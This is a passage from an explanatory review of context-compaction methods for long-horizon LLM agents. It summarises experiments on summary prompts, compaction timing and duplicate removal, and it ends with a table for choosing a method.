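Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction can destroy information, as when an agent tosses coins and later has to report one particular toss. They propose saving the complete record outside the context and letting the agent search it. This works for the coins because the question specifies what to look up, but it works less well when the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. In the session that Woolford and Suzuki studied, the agent could have rediscovered its plan from the program's code at any time, but it had come to believe that the plan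 was impossible.

### When information is recoverable but the agent stumbles

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested compaction in AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Compaction should have done almost no harm there, because the agents could look up earlier information again at any time. The agents were built on the model MiniMax-M3 and had a context of only 4,096 tokens, so compaction happened often.

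The agents' success rate fell from 85.7% with the full history to 71.4% with the best existing summary prompt. They also became less reliable. The share of tasks they solved in both of two attempts fell from 77.4% to 59.5%, while the share they solved at least once fell less, from 94.0% to 83.3%.

To find out what went wrong, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their state at each of 590 compactions and let the agent continue from there, with either the recent history intact or the summary. With the summary, the apps rejected about 11 more of every 100 first actions, and the agent repeated more of its earlier steps from the second action onwards. The runs being compared started from the same point in the same task, so a harder task cannot explain the difference.

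Agents with summaries were also worse at recognising that they had finished. Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next move at points where the original run had ended. At the smallest context size, the agent stopped 45% of the time with a summary and 77% of the time with only the most recent raw history. With the full history, it stopped 67% of the time. Even a summary that correctly records that the last email was sent may give the agent a weaker sense of its progress than the email itself would.

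Keeping only the recent history worked surprisingly well in some tests. On one set of AppWorld tasks, it matched or slightly beat summarising the history at every context size except the smallest, where it scored 42.2% against 72.8% for summaries. On another set, at 4,096 tokens, it scored 63.7% against 71.4% for summaries. Cutting the history also did more harm than summarising it in the *DeLoop* experiment.

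Rewording the summary prompt raised success rates. Min and colleagues wrote several summaries for the same moment, checked which led to fewer rejected or repeated actions, and had a model revise the prompt based on the results. Success with MiniMax-M3 rose from 71.4% to 77.1%. With the same revised prompt, Kimi-K2.7-Code rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it achieved with its full history.

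This result may help explain why Belcak and colleagues saw so little harm at similar context sizes, since they had also worked hard on their prompt, though they used different models. Most real agents use contexts far larger than 4,096 tokens, so the size of the losses in AppWorld is a poor guide to what happens when an agent compacts its context once at 300,000 tokens.

### When to compact

Salle and colleagues tried compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens on long coding and research tasks. The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or more.

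None of the four alternatives tested beat an ordinary summary written by the working model. One also deleted old tool results, and another saved the complete history to a file. Removing old reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt Opus 4.6. Having the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary also lowered GPT-5.4's score without hurting Opus 4.6. These scores cover only three papers, with two runs of each per setting, so smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

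A fixed threshold triggers a summary regardless of what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that had to establish four facts to identify a mushroom. A badly timed summary erased the facts the agent had already checked, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom" when the answer was "Medusa mushroom".

Their alternative lets the model choose when to compact its context. The software shows the model a short checklist at regular intervals. The model should compact if it has just settled part of the question, and carry on if it is stuck or in the middle of an argument. It must support its choice by quoting evidence from its own work. If it carries on, the software removes the checklist from the context. The table gives average accuracy on three search tests, with the cost per question in brackets.

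| Model | No compaction | Fixed threshold | Model decides with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

About half of the improvement came from compacting at all and half from better timing. These models needed the checklist to time compaction well. Without it, GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any time but scored 41.0%, no better than with a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues tested only open models and think stronger ones may not need the checklist.

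The benefit is larger here than on the coding tasks, probably because an unsuccessful search leaves many useless pages in the context. The earlier experiments on search agents that gave up are consistent with this.

### Removing duplicates

When a coding agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, every version stays in its history. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues found in *CORVUS* (2026) that 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads were repeats. The old versions are also natural distractors, and an agent that relies on one may try to replace a line that no longer exists.

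In one system, reading a file adds only its name to the history. Before each step, the software places the current version of every listed file at the end of the prompt, so the prompt never contains two versions of the same file. This cut input tokens by 9% to 50% on two sets of software problems, depending on the model. On one of those sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from an average of 45 steps per task to 28.

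Accuracy hardly changed, rising by about one point for three of the four models and falling by 1.2 points for the other. The stale copies seem to have caused failed edits and wasted steps rather than wrong final results, because the agents mostly recovered. The system also worked alongside other methods. With compaction, it reduced Sonnet 4.5's input from 1.04 million tokens per task to 0.64 million, although accuracy fell from 39.5% to 36.7%.

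### How practice has changed

At the end of 2024, many developers hoped that large context windows would make it unnecessary to select what the model sees. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) sums up this attitude as "just put everything in the context" and lists four things that went wrong. A false statement can enter the context and keep influencing the model, a long history can outweigh what the model learned in training, irrelevant facts can affect answers, and parts of the context can contradict one another. Breunig keeps the memory feature in chatbots switched off because the chatbots mix up work with a project for a child.

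Anthropic now tells developers to think less about the wording of a prompt and more about all the tokens the model receives. Compaction is now routine. *CTXAgent* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code trims old tool results, moves large ones into files, and replaces the history with a structured summary when the window is nearly full. OpenAI's Codex also compacts at a set limit but keeps the user's most recent messages, which should protect recent instructions.

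According to Salle and colleagues, most software compacts the context only when the window is 90% to 95% full, but *Slipstream* (2026) reports that developers often compact well before that to avoid context rot.

Some developers have gone back to keeping the full conversation history. *Context Engineering in 2026* describes tests on an AI tutor in everyday use, in which the full history worked better than summaries once caching made it cheap to resend. Compaction interferes with caching because it replaces text that the model has already processed, which is partly why it raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol at list prices. Shortening a conversation that fits comfortably in the window may cost more than it saves.

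### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on where the information would be if the context lost it.

| Kind of task | Method to try first | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short chat that has gone wrong | New conversation with the full request | The user forgets a detail | Moderate, from older models |
| A few facts in long documents | Selective reading | The search misses facts in unexpected wording | Strong that it works, weak that the shorter context is the reason |
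| Counting or comparing across a whole text | Going through it in pieces, with a program keeping the tally | Errors in individual pieces | Moderate |
| Coding with all progress in files | Compaction, with the original request word for word | Loss of decisions and prohibitions | Moderate, mostly from short runs |
| Long searches with many dead ends | Compaction after each settled part of the question | Loss of facts already checked | Moderate, from open models |
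| Work that a user keeps redirecting | Full history while it fits, then compaction that keeps every user message | Cost, and loss of unstated decisions | Weak |
| Many independent subtasks | A separate model instance for each | Inconsistent decisions between instances | Weak |

Delegation is the least tested of these methods. Salle and colleagues left a comparison with compaction to future work, and the earlier search experiments gave mixed results. It is still a natural choice for the forty leases, since no renewal depends on another. Each instance would receive one lease and the landlord's exact rules, including the one about deposits. An ordinary program would record which leases were finished.
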